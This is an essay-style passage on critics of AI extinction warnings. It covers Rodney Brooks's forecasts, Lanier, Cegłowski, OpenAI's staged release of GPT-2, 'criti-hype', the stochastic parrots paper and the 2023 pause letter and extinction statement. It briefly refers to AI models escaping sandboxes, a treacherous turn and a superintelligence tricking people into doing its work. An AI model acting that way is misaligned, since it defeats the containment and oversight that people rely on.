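**Imagining magic.** Brooks thought people treated future AI as Isaac Newton might treat an iPhone. Newton couldn't explain the phone, so he would have no idea of its limits. He might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold, and he wouldn't realise that it needed charging. When Brooks doubted the power of future AI, people told him he didn't understand how powerful it would be, a claim nobody can test. His complaint is fair when applied to anyone who gives superintelligence unlimited powers. But someone who doesn't understand a technology can also expect too little of it. Newton might not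 guess that the phone could reach people anywhere in the world.

Brooks's best point at the time was probably that people wrongly infer an AI system's broader competence from its performance on one task. If a person tells us that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume they also know what shape a Frisbee is and whether it is edible. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the same caption but couldn't answer either question.

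It applies less well to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can answer these questions easily. According to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted in January 2026, earlier landmark systems such as AlphaGo each had one purpose, but training language models unexpectedly made them general. The same kind of system can now discuss Frisbees and prove famous mathematical conjectures.

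People can still make the error. When Brooks first asked ChatGPT for help with a programming job, it gave him detailed instructions for using Apple library functions that did not exist. A person who wrote such precise instructions would almost certainly know the library. In a Newsweek interview included in Robust AI's *The Myth Buster*, Brooks said that LLMs don't know what is true, only which words work together.

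**Exponentials.** When Brooks ran his MIT laboratory, he used to show sponsors how much storage Apple's iPod music player offered for about $400. The figure doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate, a $400 iPod would have held about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The best iPod that year held 128, and the top iPhone held 256. The doubling had stopped because people could already carry all their music.

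Exponential growth can also reach a physical limit, or a trend may never have been exponential. Brooks thought progress in AI had never been exponential, because deep learning had taken thirty years to develop, nobody had predicted its success, and no law determined when the next breakthrough would come.

He was right that breakthroughs are irregular, but that doesn't mean the next one is far away. The main paper behind LLMs appeared in June 2017, three months before his essay. Demand for intelligence also seems unlikely to run out as demand for music storage did. An intelligence explosion would not depend on any past trend continuing.

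**Hollywood scenarios.** Brooks thought that people who fear superintelligence make the same mistake as films that add one startling invention to a world that otherwise stays the same, as films often do. In *Blade Runner*, a detective uses a pay phone to call a robot that is almost indistinguishable from a human. Brooks expected less intelligent, belligerent machines to appear long before any evil superintelligence, and merely grumpy ones to appear before those, with people adapting along the way.

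The sandbox escapes partly support Brooks's argument, because they served as a warning and were far from catastrophic. But people still have to act on such warnings, and a treacherous turn is dangerous because it comes without warning. His argument is strongest if progress is slow enough for people to learn from each generation of machines before the next arrives.

Brooks argued that new technology is deployed slowly. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres on a motorway at 90 kilometres per hour, yet thirty years later self-driving cars were still not in general use. Factories changed even more slowly. Most factories, including new ones, relied on a type of controller introduced in 1968, and reconfiguring one could take weeks of rewiring. Brooks called it "a nutty fantasy" that a paperclip machine could seize the world's resources, because people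 would be dealing with physical wiring for decades.

This is good evidence that AI will be slow to take over physical jobs. It is weaker evidence against superintelligence, because a machine much cleverer than people might pay or trick them into doing the wiring, though Brooks would probably call that magic. The disagreement is about how much intelligence can achieve when the physical world is slow to change, which was also Ernest Davis's doubt about Bostrom's book.

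### A page of code

Brooks supported his doubts about the Singularity with a testable claim. In 2017 he wrote that no program could understand a one-page computer program as well as a student one month into a first programming course. AI was therefore, he argued, a long way from writing AI systems better than people could. He added that researchers had spent thirty years studying a worm with only 302 neurons and were less than halfway to simulating it.

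The claim about code was reasonable then but is false now. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Engineers got this far without simulating any brain, even a worm's. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, a yearly review of his own forecasts, Brooks (2026) acknowledged "real progress" in coding assistants but described programming as a narrow field.

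Programming may be narrow, but it matters more than almost any other skill for the scenario Brooks was attacking, because AI systems are software. AI's programming ability is one reason Lifland and colleagues think AI is already speeding up AI research. Brooks could answer that coding agents still don't "understand" programs, since "understand" is one of his suitcase words. Even so, an agent that does a professional's work would easily pass a beginner's exam. Brooks had offered the beginner's level as a sign of how far AI had to go, and AI went from below that level to doing professional work in about nine years.

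### The dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel. He promised to review it every year until 2050, when he would be 95. In most entries he predicted that something would not happen before a given year, and in some that it would happen by a given year. He marked others "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

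Brooks did not think superintelligence was a foolish goal. That July he published four essays called "Steps Toward Super Intelligence", the last about what to work on now, according to Robohub's *Rodney Brooks on the future of robotics and AI* (2018).

The table gives some of the predictions, with his assessments from the January scorecard and from *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), which he posted on 26 July.

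| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Right: LLMs, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context that avoids repeated patterns | In laboratories no earlier than 2023, in use in 2025 | Too optimistic: LLMs still lack long-term memory |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | In laboratories no earlier than 2026, on sale no earlier than 2030 | No demonstration so far |
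| A robot that helps elderly people physically with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Right, called early |
| A robot that carries parcels from a vehicle to inside the front door | In laboratories no earlier than 2025, in use no earlier than 2028 | Right, called early |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Right, called early under a looser definition |
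| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Still open |

Brooks concluded in January that his predictions had "held up pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic overall. The Los Angeles Times welcomed his scorecard as a debunking of technological hype in *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars* (2026).

A pessimist can easily do well with predictions of the form "no earlier than 2028", which are correct if the event happens in 2029 or never happens. Brooks's record in robotics is still good, because many readers in 2018 thought he was far too pessimistic. In July 2026 he knew of no robot that could reliably help an elderly person out of bed or onto a toilet. He had expected more research money to go into the problem and was sorry that his prediction was right.

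His success with LLMs is more doubtful. He had predicted something *beyond* deep learning, but as he explains in the same scorecard, LLMs are deep learning networks with many more layers. He admits that he had no idea it would be LLMs and that he was lucky with the date. He had also predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories that the era of deep learning was over, but that era had not ended.

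Brooks has changed his criteria most for driverless taxis. In January 2025 he added a category, "hemming and hawing", for developments that resemble what he said would take longer but are not what companies had promised. Remote staff advise the cars of Waymo, Google's taxi company, and gig workers earn about $20 for jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for human confirmation at dark traffic lights that the answers came late, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

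In July 2026 Brooks relaxed his definition for the fifty-city prediction so that cars with remote help would count. This made it harder for him to be right, but he was still confident because Waymo had served only five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. He did not relax the definition for every prediction, and his table still gives 2032 as the earliest date for a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points in even part of one major US city. Waymo arguably offers this already, so that prediction would probably be wrong under the looser definition.

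Overall, Brooks has judged physical machines much more accurately than software. Slow progress in robotics is only a partial answer to Bostrom's argument, because Bostrom defined superintelligence by cognitive ability.

### Whom Brooks blamed for the exaggeration

Brooks complained about AI hype years before it became a common objection to extinction warnings. In 2017 he called some large companies' marketing of AI "truly delusional". He also accused research institutions' press offices of leaving out the careful qualifications in scientific results. He thought that researchers had found an interesting problem in misaligned machines and used their prominence to promote it as urgent, and that "AI hangers-on" had then turned it into an existential problem for mankind.

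Brooks thought that companies oversold their products and researchers oversold the danger. He did not claim that companies exaggerated the danger to sell their products, and does not seem to have done so since.

Brooks has recently attacked the promises made in commercial hype. In a September 2025 essay on humanoid robots, he used the phrase "pure fantasy thinking". *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) repeated the phrase as his verdict on Musk's vision of robot assistants. Brooks has a commercial interest in this argument because his current company, Robust AI, makes mobile robots for warehouses and factories, but he has been building humanoids since 1992 and knows their problems well.

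Brooks (2026) wrote in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* on 1 August 2026 that "hype-notists manipulate capital markets through their promises". He meant promises that AI and robots will soon replace huge numbers of workers and somehow make everyone rich. He did not mention extinction. When a reader suggested that new technologies now spread faster, he replied that people always want to believe their own time is special, and compared this to expecting the return of Jesus.

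This complaint resembles the later charge against AI companies, since in both, somebody exaggerates what AI can do and investors pay for it. But the later charge also depends on investors taking a warning of catastrophe as a kind of promise, which Brooks had not discussed.

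## How talk of danger came to be seen as hype, 2014–2022

Brooks blamed press offices and marketing departments for exaggerating AI. Other critics in those years asked what people gained from believing in superintelligence, and some compared the belief to a religion whose priests benefited from it.

### Lanier and the pyramid builders

The computer scientist and musician Jaron Lanier (2014) answered the warnings from Hawking and Musk in *The Myth Of AI*. He thought that people who look forward to machines taking over and people who dread it share a mythology in which computers are turning into a superior form of life. He thought this mythology, with its end of days and supreme being, harmed science as religion had in the past. He did not object to the techniques themselves, and had been chief scientist of the company that got Google into face recognition.

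Lanier's main example of the harm was automatic translation. A translation program learns from the work of millions of human translators, and it needs new examples every day because slang and current events keep changing. Technology companies present the result as a freestanding artificial mind. Customers forget about the translators, and nobody pays them for their examples. Lanier compared this to telling labourers that they are building a pyramid for a god when they are building it for an elite.

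By 2014, Lanier was already arguing that somebody profits from an exaggerated picture of AI. In his account, the profit comes from unpaid work rather than fear, and he gives investors no reason to welcome a prediction of doom. He also liked most of the people who had grown rich from such work, and thought he was probably one of them.

Lanier imagined that somebody works out how to print cheap assassination drones. He argued that the drones would kill people whether teenagers, an AI or a random process sent them, so society has to control the drones. He thought that worrying about the software was a way to avoid this uncomfortable political problem.

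This objection would hold even if superintelligence were only ten years away, so it adds to Ng's and Brooks's doubts about timing. It works well for a single weapon. But a superintelligence whose drones were taken away would look for something else to use, unlike a random process. Terrorists would too, but they aren't cleverer than everyone trying to stop them.

Lanier shared the doubts about timing. He pointed out that faster progress doesn't show the goal is near if nobody knows where it is. Sotala's reply to Brooks, that such ignorance doesn't show the goal is far away either, applies here too.

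Edge, the website that published the essay, collected replies to it. In one, Stuart Russell made the argument about omitted variables that MIRI later quoted against Brooks. That argument does not depend on belief in a new form of life.

### Cegłowski's outside view

In *The Idea That Eats Smart People*, a talk given in Zagreb, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski (2016) granted Bostrom more than most critics did. He readily accepted that the brain is ordinary matter, and he saw no physical law that stops intelligence at the human level. He offered no date for superintelligence but raised eleven objections to the rest of the argument, most of them partly jokes.

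In the best known of Cegłowski's examples, Stephen Hawking wants his cat to get into a carrier. If the cat refuses, Hawking's far greater intelligence doesn't help him. Cegłowski also cited the Australian soldiers who tried to cull emus with machine guns in the 1930s and failed. Both examples restate Ernest Davis's doubt about intelligence and power more memorably. But they are badly chosen, because most owners do get their cats to the vet, and settlers wiped out Tasmania's emus in the nineteenth century without making it a priority.

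His objections to an intelligence explosion are better. He pointed out that he couldn't find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery and keep operating on it until he was the world's best neurosurgeon. A trained neural network might be just as tangled, with no obvious way to make it cleverer except retraining it on more data. He also thought that intelligence belongs to a whole civilisation. Intel's best chip designers, alone on a desert island, would need centuries to make a microchip.

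Cegłowski was right that progress would come from training fairly simple networks on huge amounts of data. But an AI can speed up progress without operating on its own brain, by writing the code and running the experiments for its successor. It would also start in a data centre rather than on a desert island, with the rest of civilisation still running outside.

In the second half of the talk, Cegłowski turned to the believers. He asked his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who say a UFO is coming. They might have an argument nobody can refute, he said, but an outsider can see that they are a cult and should trust that impression. He thought AI risk looked similar. He said its believers expect to build a god and claim that the fate of the world depends on acting now, and "of course, they need money!" He also counted four ways they hoped to become immortal.

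This is a sensible way to treat an argument one can't judge for oneself, but odd people are sometimes right. Cegłowski himself opens with a strange worry that deserved checking. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, somebody asked whether it might set the atmosphere on fire, and physicists at Los Alamos worked out that it wouldn't. Cegłowski says they could be confident because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, and that nobody understands minds that well. If so, the fear about AI is harder to settle, but that doesn't make it less likely to be true.

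Like Ng, Cegłowski argued that worrying about superintelligence was a distraction. He said the urgent questions were about how people could use AI to exploit other people. The technology industry, he said, had built a powerful system of surveillance while its leaders were preoccupied with "a crazy idea". One of those leaders was Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and now heads OpenAI. Cegłowski accused Altman of behaving like the scheming superintelligence that Altman imagined.

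He described people who were "genuinely persuaded" and did not accuse Altman of pretending, which makes his criticism an awkward precursor to the later complaint that companies use fear to sell AI. A sincere believer can profit from a belief, but a critic who calls the same executive both a religious fanatic and a cynical salesman has to explain how one person can be both.

Gray's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answered the talk point by point for MIRI. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* was still recommending the talk in June 2026. It quoted Cegłowski's remark that AI risk is "completely inaccessible to experiment" but left out his qualifier, "given our current technology". The omission matters because by that summer models were escaping from their sandboxes, which gave researchers something to examine.

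### GPT-2 and the accusation of publicity

In February 2019, OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, gave critics of AI warnings an example of a developer warning about its own product, the language model GPT-2. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given an opening sentence, it could continue for a page or more, often coherently, though it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

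In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of 14 February, OpenAI said it was withholding the full model, the training data and the training code. It released a technical paper and a model about 8% of the size. It said it feared that people would produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk, such as fake news and spam. OpenAI mentioned neither extinction nor superintelligence. It called the decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could rebuild the model. It hoped that few would do so at first, which would leave time for discussion.

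Headline writers were less careful. The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton (2019) noted on his blog, *Approximately Correct*, that Wired had called GPT-2 "too dangerous to make public" and that the Guardian had told readers to brace for the robot apocalypse.

Many researchers thought OpenAI had wanted this. Packt Hub collected some of their tweets. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also worked for the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping up its work, spreading fear and preventing other scientists from reproducing the results. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech called the announcement a "win-win-win" for OpenAI because the work was good, secrecy made it look better, and OpenAI could talk about saving the world. In a tweet reproduced by The Next Web, Matt Gardner of the Allen Institute for AI complained that journalists had seen the large model under an embargo, while no researcher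 he knew of had. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news, so perhaps people should stop making babies.

Gardner's point about the embargo is the best evidence for the accusation. A laboratory that mainly wanted advice about a risky model would surely have shown it to more experts first. OpenAI's cautious wording is evidence against the accusation. Lipton thought OpenAI might have been genuinely concerned, but said it had a history of using its blog to promote immature work. In the comments below his post, he called the affair a "PR stunt".

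Other critics disagreed with OpenAI without questioning its motives. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that the best defence against deceptive technology is for everyone to know about it. He thought Photoshop did little damage because people learned to distrust photographs.

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) came closest to properly weighing OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop the methods behind such models, estimated that another group could copy GPT-2 within a few months for about $100,000. Withholding it would therefore give society a short time to prepare, much as security researchers warn software makers about a flaw before publishing it. But a foreign government could easily afford to make a copy, while the volunteers who might defend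 against its propaganda could not. Howard didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model, but he was sure that his colleagues were wrong to call it nothing special, because every layperson he had spoken to was amazed by it.

In May OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported |
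|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Concern about deceptive text at scale |
| May | 355 million | Less risk than from the full model, and many groups could already build something similar |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

OpenAI's outside partners found that misuse was possible. In OpenAI's August update, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had chosen the GPT-2 samples. By November, an extremism research centre at the Middlebury Institute had adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI also admitted that it could not know about every threat.

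The lack of misuse doesn't settle the argument, because the delay may have helped or GPT-2 may have written too poorly to be useful to spammers. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as such programs became more reliable. The delay probably gained little time, since other groups had copied the model by August. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Oren Etzioni applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His own institute had done much the same with its text generator, Grover, which suggests the caution was defensible, whether or not the publicity was.

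GPT-2 gave critics a pattern to look for, in which a developer says its model is too risky to release and the warning makes the model famous. They saw it again in 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model. But in 2019 the researchers who complained of hype were mostly comparing GPT-2 with other models of the day. They were right that it was not a major technical advance, though they were less aware of how much more the same method would achieve with more data and computing power.

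### Vinsel and the word "criti-hype"

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, accused critics of technology companies of spreading hype themselves. His February 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong* is about people who attack these companies but believe everything the companies claim for their products. Doug Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* quotes the central passages. Vinsel defines criti-hype as criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". He writes that such critics keep the promoters' picture of extraordinary change but replace the benefits with dangers, as if they took start-ups' press releases and covered them with hellscapes.

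His main examples concern social media. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff argued that companies such as Google and Facebook collect data about people's lives to predict and then change their behaviour. *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix film, featured former employees of these companies and dramatised the idea with scenes in which three men in a control room, representing an algorithm, choose what to put on a teenager's phone to keep him looking at it.

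Vinsel objected that both relied too heavily on the companies' own account of their powers. An advertising company, for example, tells its customers that it knows people well enough to change what they buy, and it has an incentive to exaggerate. A critic who accepts this claim and warns that the same power could swing an election makes the company look sinister, but also vouches for its product as an independent expert. The criticism may therefore encourage businesses to advertise with the company.

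In Pluralistic's *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype*, the writer Cory Doctorow accused Barack Obama of repeating the technology industry's myths about itself by blaming "the algorithm" for the spread of conspiracy theories. Doctorow thought that anyone who says technology companies brainwash people with machine learning gives those companies a giant boost.

Vinsel also criticized universities. Since at least the 1990s, he wrote, researchers had won grants to study the social effects of one emerging technology after another, and many of them had increased the hype. A researcher who wants money to study the ethics of a technology has to persuade somebody that the technology will matter. In 2024, according to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained that academics who deplore the harms of technology often study fashionable inventions that aren't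 causing those harms, because hardly anyone uses them yet.

Vinsel's mechanism depends on the sales claim being false or at least doubtful. If a company says its new pesticide kills every insect in a field, and an ecologist warns that it will kill the bees, the ecologist has repeated the company's claim and may be right. Calling the warning criti-hype doesn't answer it, because someone still has to find out what the pesticide does. The word also fits Bostrom's book rather badly, since he reasoned from the possible goals of a hypothetical machine and did not need to believe any company's claims about its products.

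Some later writers used "criti-hype" as Vinsel had. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, warned campaigners against criti-hype about software that is supposed to read emotions from faces, and advised them to argue that it cannot work, because complaining about bias can imply that a fairer version would. LeCun (2023) praised Vinsel's essay in February 2023 for giving a name to work that "magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology". The term suited LeCun, who worked for Meta, a company that the social media critics Vinsel wrote about had attacked.

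Others soon directed the accusation at the companies themselves. Vice interviewed Vinsel for a podcast about the idea that big technology companies want people to think AI will kill everyone, and introduced such fears as what "people tell you when they're selling something". In Vinsel's original account, critics help a company by mistake, and the company only has to exaggerate its product's benefits. When the company's own chief executive gives the warning, the accusation no longer depends on a gullible outsider, and the accuser has to show why frightening people would be good for business. Vinsel's essay offers a possible reason, that a threat can advertise a product's power, but no evidence that AI companies had planned to use warnings this way.

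### Stochastic parrots and LaMDA

A month after Vinsel's essay, four researchers published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major were linguists at the University of Washington. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", had led Google's research team on AI ethics. Google had asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She left in December 2020. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Google fired Mitchell two months later.

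"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is about the problems with ever larger language models. Training them uses a lot of energy, and the internet text they are trained on overrepresents some groups of people and contains a great deal of abuse. The paper's best-known argument is that a language model strings words together according to how often they occur together in its training data, without reference to what they mean. The title therefore calls the model a parrot, and "stochastic" because the process involves chance. According to the paper, readers find the result meaningful because they are used to text written by people, so they read an intention into it.

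This can hurt people even if the model is stupid. The paper describes how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man in 2017 after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". The translation read fluently, so the police could not tell from it that it was wrong. The four also worried that extremists would use language models to produce propaganda, and cited work on GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, from the Middlebury centre that had helped OpenAI. They thus agreed with part of OpenAI's 2019 warning but rejected the idea that such a model understands anything.

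People still dispute whether language models understand what they write, and the answer depends partly on what "understand" means. The parrot comparison fits the models of 2021 better than it fits later ones that prove new theorems. Like Searle's argument about consciousness, it would not refute Bostrom even if it were correct.

In June 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, believed the company's chatbot system LaMDA was sentient. He had been testing it for hateful language, and published conversations in which it described a deep fear of being turned off. LaMDA had learned from enormous amounts of human writing, in which many people and fictional robots are afraid to die, so its statements were weak evidence that it felt anything. Google said its staff had reviewed Lemoine's claims and found no support for them. It put him on leave and dismissed him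 in July.

Gebru and Mitchell wrote in the same newspaper that they had warned Google about this. They argued that the problem went beyond one engineer's credulity. Technology companies, they wrote, had talked for years as though they were close to building a superior intelligence, and the attention this attracted kept people from asking about the data and the harm to users. Days before the story broke, a Google vice-president, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, had written in *The Economist* that talking to LaMDA made him feel the ground shift under his feet.

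The case supports Gebru, Mitchell and Bender's view that people readily imagine a mind behind fluent text. It is much weaker evidence that companies profit from the mistake, because Google denied the man's claim and fired him. Still, by the end of 2022 the three had a well-developed argument that talk of powerful machine minds flatters the companies and hides what their products do. They had so far aimed it at claims of sentience. In March 2023 they and Angelina McMillan-Major, who wrote the parrots paper with them, used it against an open letter that warned of machines that might replace humanity.

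## Extinction warnings called hype and lobbying, from 2023

Researchers had accused OpenAI of seeking publicity over GPT-2 in 2019, but few people said the same of extinction warnings in general until two public statements in 2023. In March, an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months. In May, a one-sentence statement warned of extinction. No executive of a major AI company had signed the letter, but the heads of three signed the May statement, and many critics asked what they stood to gain.

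### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March and became public on 28 March. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns about large-scale risks from technology, and its president is the physicist Max Tegmark. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules.

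The letter does not contain the word "extinction". Its signatories asked whether to let machines flood the world with propaganda, whether to automate all the jobs, and whether to develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They said unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions.

More than 2,000 people had signed the letter by 31 March and 27,565 by 5 May. The Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories includes Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Most of the others are professors, including Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Three DeepMind researchers signed, and so did Gary Marcus, who is better known for criticizing language models as unreliable. The director of *The Social Dilemma*, a film Lee Vinsel had used as an example of criti-hype, also signed.

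The call for a pause would have been strange marketing for OpenAI, since it asked OpenAI to stop. Musk had more to gain from a pause than OpenAI did, and journalists soon reported that he was backing a rival to ChatGPT.

The letter was more open to criticism for its account of what AI could already do. It described current systems as becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" and cited two papers about GPT-4, one by OpenAI and the other by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Vinsel had complained about this habit of repeating a company's description of its product and adding warnings about its dangers. But relying on a company's claim is a mistake only if the claim is wrong, and this one was only early. GPT-4 fell well short of people at many ordinary tasks, but the agents of 2026 do professional programmers' work.

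### The replies of March 2023

Emily Bender almost immediately called the letter AI hype in a Twitter thread. The letter's first reference was the paper on stochastic parrots, which she had written with three co-authors. Bender pointed out that they had never been worried about AI being too powerful.

On 31 March the four published a joint reply through the Distributed AI Research Institute, or DAIR (2023), which Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, which they had made themselves in 2021, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic pictures and text. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals and turned attention to imaginary minds while companies were exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power in a few hands.

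They also argued that exaggeration does harm, because people who believe there is a mind behind ChatGPT trust its output too readily and blame the program for damage that its makers should answer for. The four wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs.

The four overstated their complaint that the letter addressed none of the current harms. The letter mentions propaganda and jobs, and it calls for auditing and for liability when AI causes harm. But they were right that it doesn't mention the people who label the data or the artists whose work companies had used without paying.

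DAIR's reply objects that the letter inflates AI's abilities and distracts people, whatever the signatories' motives. It attributes their interest in hypothetical risks to longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now, which it calls a dangerous ideology. It does not accuse them of trying to make money.

Brian Merchant, a *Los Angeles Times* columnist, made the accusation about money in a column published the same day. He thought doomsaying suited OpenAI because customers would want to buy a product they believed could remake the world. According to Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023), he expected OpenAI to profit from a rush of contracts with businesses. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* developed the same idea by quoting Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had called the transition to superintelligence perhaps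 the most important, hopeful and scary project in history.

### One sentence in May

The Center for AI Safety published its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) on 30 May. The statement's signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", on a par with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported more than 350 signatories in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*.

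This time company leaders signed, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. No leader of Meta signed. More than a hundred AI professors also signed, along with specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear weapons.

Geoffrey Hinton, Peter Norvig and Stuart Russell also signed. All three had answered the 2016 survey that Oren Etzioni took as evidence that experts saw no threat.

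The statement was short because the signatories disagreed about what the danger would look like and how to prevent it. Columbia Journalism Review quoted Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, as saying that a long list of proposed measures "dilutes the message". The short statement was easy to sign, but it left readers to guess what the companies wanted. Two weeks earlier, Altman had suggested to the Senate that the government license the most capable models, so many critics assumed he wanted licensing.

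### The replies to the statement

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientists Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan (2023) wrote the most careful reply. They accepted that AI had made "a leap forward" that year, and that this had perhaps raised the chance of a future system wiping out humanity, but they denied that preventing extinction by AI was a global priority.

They mainly argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. If the signatories thought such a system was still some way off and needed an unpredictable scientific advance, as the three suspected, then more urgent risks should come first. This is a milder version of Andrew Ng's old objection that gives no date and keeps extreme risks in the discussion.

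The dilemma omits people who thought the danger might be ten years away and might take ten years to prepare for. Hendrycks seems to have been one of them. He said in the press release that it was not too early to set up safeguards, since the public had paid no attention to pandemics before COVID-19 either.

Lazar and colleagues also argued that people misusing AI would cause any given harm long before a rogue machine did. They worried that industry leaders who warned about rogue machines were proposing rules that would strengthen their own power. Neither point requires AI to be weak, and if anything, power over AI matters more when AI can do more.

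The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) reported the statement as news on the day it appeared. The words "marketing ploy" appear only in the web address, but the story quoted Merchant's view that doomsaying helps somebody in Altman's position sell things. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz pointed out in the story that the Center for AI Safety did not make its funding clear, and speculated that the publicity might be connected to AI executives' calls for regulation. Facebook had once asked for regulation too, and gained a say when legislators wrote the laws. The center did not immediately answer the newspaper's question about its funding.

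Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quoted harsher criticism from Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, who called the warning "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Baker thought it distracted the public and regulators from exploited labour, stolen data and the energy AI consumes. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to someone shouting "hold me back!" before a fight, and said they were bluffing. But he also told the magazine that most of them meant well. A bluffer knows he is weaker than he pretends, so Rushkoff can hardly have meant both remarks about the same people.

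Salon collected further objections the next day. The philosopher Émile Torres wrote that these people would never sign a similar document about harms their own companies were already causing. Robert Bateman, a technology writer, recalled that Altman had talked a few weeks earlier about leaving the European market over a proposed law on training data transparency.

Wong (2023) added in *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, that in the weeks before the statement, executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had toured capitals and appeared before Congress to ask for limited regulation.

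### Four ways a warning could pay

These critics made at least four arguments, each based on a different assumption, though people often quote them together as if they made only one.

| What the warning is supposed to do | Who argued this in 2023 | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Make AI seem more capable | DAIR, Rushkoff | AI is less capable than the warning implies |
| Bring in customers or investors | Merchant, Techdirt | Buyers take danger as a sign of quality |
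| Distract from present harms | DAIR, Bender, Baker, Torres | Concern about extinction reduces concern about other harms |
| Win favourable rules | Lazar and colleagues, Kantrowitz | The rules would cost rivals more than they cost the companies asking for them |

Only the claim that AI's abilities were exaggerated is directly about how good AI is, and progress since 2023 has weakened it the most. By contrast, investors might put a lot of money into a company after a frightening speech even if the speech was accurate. Lazar and colleagues, who conceded the most about AI's progress, relied mainly on the arguments about urgency and power.

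The arguments about distraction and regulatory capture also imply different aims. A company that uses extinction warnings to distract legislators presumably wants fewer laws, while one seeking regulatory capture wants a new law. Bateman's example suggests how a company might want both, by supporting licences for powerful future models while opposing disclosure of the data in its current ones. That is a reasonable suspicion about Altman in May 2023, but not about Hinton or Bengio, who had no model to license.

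The accusation of regulatory capture has lasted longest, and it's easiest to understand with open models. OpenAI sells access to models that run on its own computers. A group that publishes a model lets anybody download and run a copy, often for free, so customers may stop paying OpenAI. Suppose a law then requires developers to be able to shut down any of their models in an emergency. OpenAI can do that by switching off its own machines. The group that published its model can't, because thousands of strangers have copies, so the law would force it, but not OpenAI, to change its business.

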